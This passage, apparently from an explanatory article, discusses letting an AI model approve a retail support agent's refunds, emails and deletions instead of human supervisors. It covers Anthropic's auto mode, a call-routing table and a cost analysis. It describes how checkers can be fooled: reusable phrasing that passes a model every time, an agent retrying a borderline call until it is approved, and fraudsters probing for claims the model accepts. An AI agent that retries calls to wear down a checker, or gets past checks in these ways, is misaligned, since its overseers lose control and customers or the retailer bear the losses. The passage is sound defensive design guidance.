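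When Anthropic launched auto mode, it acknowledged that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In August it still advised people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which are the systems that customers or staff depend on.

A model's mistakes are also less independent than those of several people. A doctored courier notice that fools one supervisor may not fool the next, but phrasing that gets past a model once will probably work again, and a fraudster can use it in fifty claims in one night. This is compatible with Willison's objection that models are unpredictable, because a model can consistently misjudge one kind of claim and still give varying answers on borderline calls. An agent that keeps retrying a borderline call may therefore eventually get it approved. The limits on repeated blocks address the retries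 but not the consistent misjudgments.

A model that checks an agent's calls may miss the same problems the agent does, particularly if one company trained both. Adding more models may not fix this. When three models graded tools for Li and colleagues, they often agreed on a grade that a person thought too low.

A repeated mistake is at least easier to correct in a model than in a team of supervisors, because retraining the whole team takes longer. Anthropic changed its checker after Apollo's attacks and tested it again, and the new version then applied to every session.

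Responsibility for an approval is harder to hand over to a model. If a supervisor approves a bad deletion, the retailer can ask why, give them more training or withdraw their authority. These steps do little to hold a model accountable. The person who let the model approve deletions has to answer for the result, so the registry should name that person for every class of calls that a model may approve.

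### Who decides at the retailer

Anthropic offers model approval outside coding too. Under its *Permission policies*, a developer can set each tool to run automatically, wait for approval, or use "auto". In "auto", Anthropic's server runs the call, denies it or pauses it for a person. The policies cover MCP tools such as the payments company's issue_refund, but not tools that run inside the retailer's own application, so the retailer would have to build a check for those.

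Copying a coding agent's check for the support agent would be a mistake, though, because auto mode, like RATION, trusts the user's messages, and the support agent's user may be a fraudster. The application needs to give the checking model the retailer's refund policy, the verified order and the courier's record, and the model should treat the customer's message only as an unverified claim.

With the narrower email tool and the higher refund threshold from the previous section, the retailer could divide its 1,200 daily calls as follows. The figures for how the larger refunds and the emails are each split are invented, and refund amounts are again totals over 30 days.

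| Call | Calls a day | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, look-ups of the customer's own record, courier pages, drafts, order documents, refunds up to $25 | 1,048 | Code |
| Replies to the customer who wrote | 60 | Model |
| Refunds above $25 and up to $150 | 52 | Model |
| Refunds above $150 and up to $500 | 15 | Model |
| Emails to a courier's claims desk | 5 | Model |
| Refunds above $500 | 7 | Person |
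| Other emails with an attachment or an outside recipient | 3 | Person |
| Deletions | 6 | Person |
| Exports of the customer list | 4 | Person |

The model would decide 132 calls, of which only 20 would otherwise wait for a supervisor. The other 112 would run with no check of this kind, so there the model adds protection instead of replacing a person. For example, it could flag a reply to J. Martin that quotes a different customer's address.

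The $500 limit comes from the earlier cost test. Suppose one refund in 100 is wrong, a supervisor catches 80% of the wrong ones, and a review costs $1.75 including the delay. Without a model, review saves money only on refunds above about $220. If a model screens the refunds first and misses 17% of the wrong ones, about one in 580 of the refunds it clears is wrong, and review saves money only above about $1,270. The retailer should keep its limit well below that figure, because the 17% miss rate comes from coding and fraudsters will look for claims that the model accepts.

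A person still approves deletions and exports because a single mistake could do serious damage and there are only ten a day. A supervisor can spend several minutes on each one.

The retailer can also tolerate a more cautious model than a programmer can. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls in a session, so Anthropic needed the second stage to cut false alarms. If the retailer used only a fast filter and sent whatever it flagged to a supervisor, a false-alarm rate of 8.5% on 132 calls would add about 11 requests a day. With the 20 that always go to a person, the total would be about 31, down from 40 now. The filter alone also missed fewer overreaching actions than the two stages combined.

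Those rates may not carry over to refunds, so the retailer should measure its own before the model decides anything. It can run the model alongside the supervisors for a few weeks and compare their answers, then add planted requests where the right answer is known. The retailer can test the model on a thousand planted requests overnight, compared with one a day for a supervisor. It should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model, just as it reviews a tool whose definition has changed.
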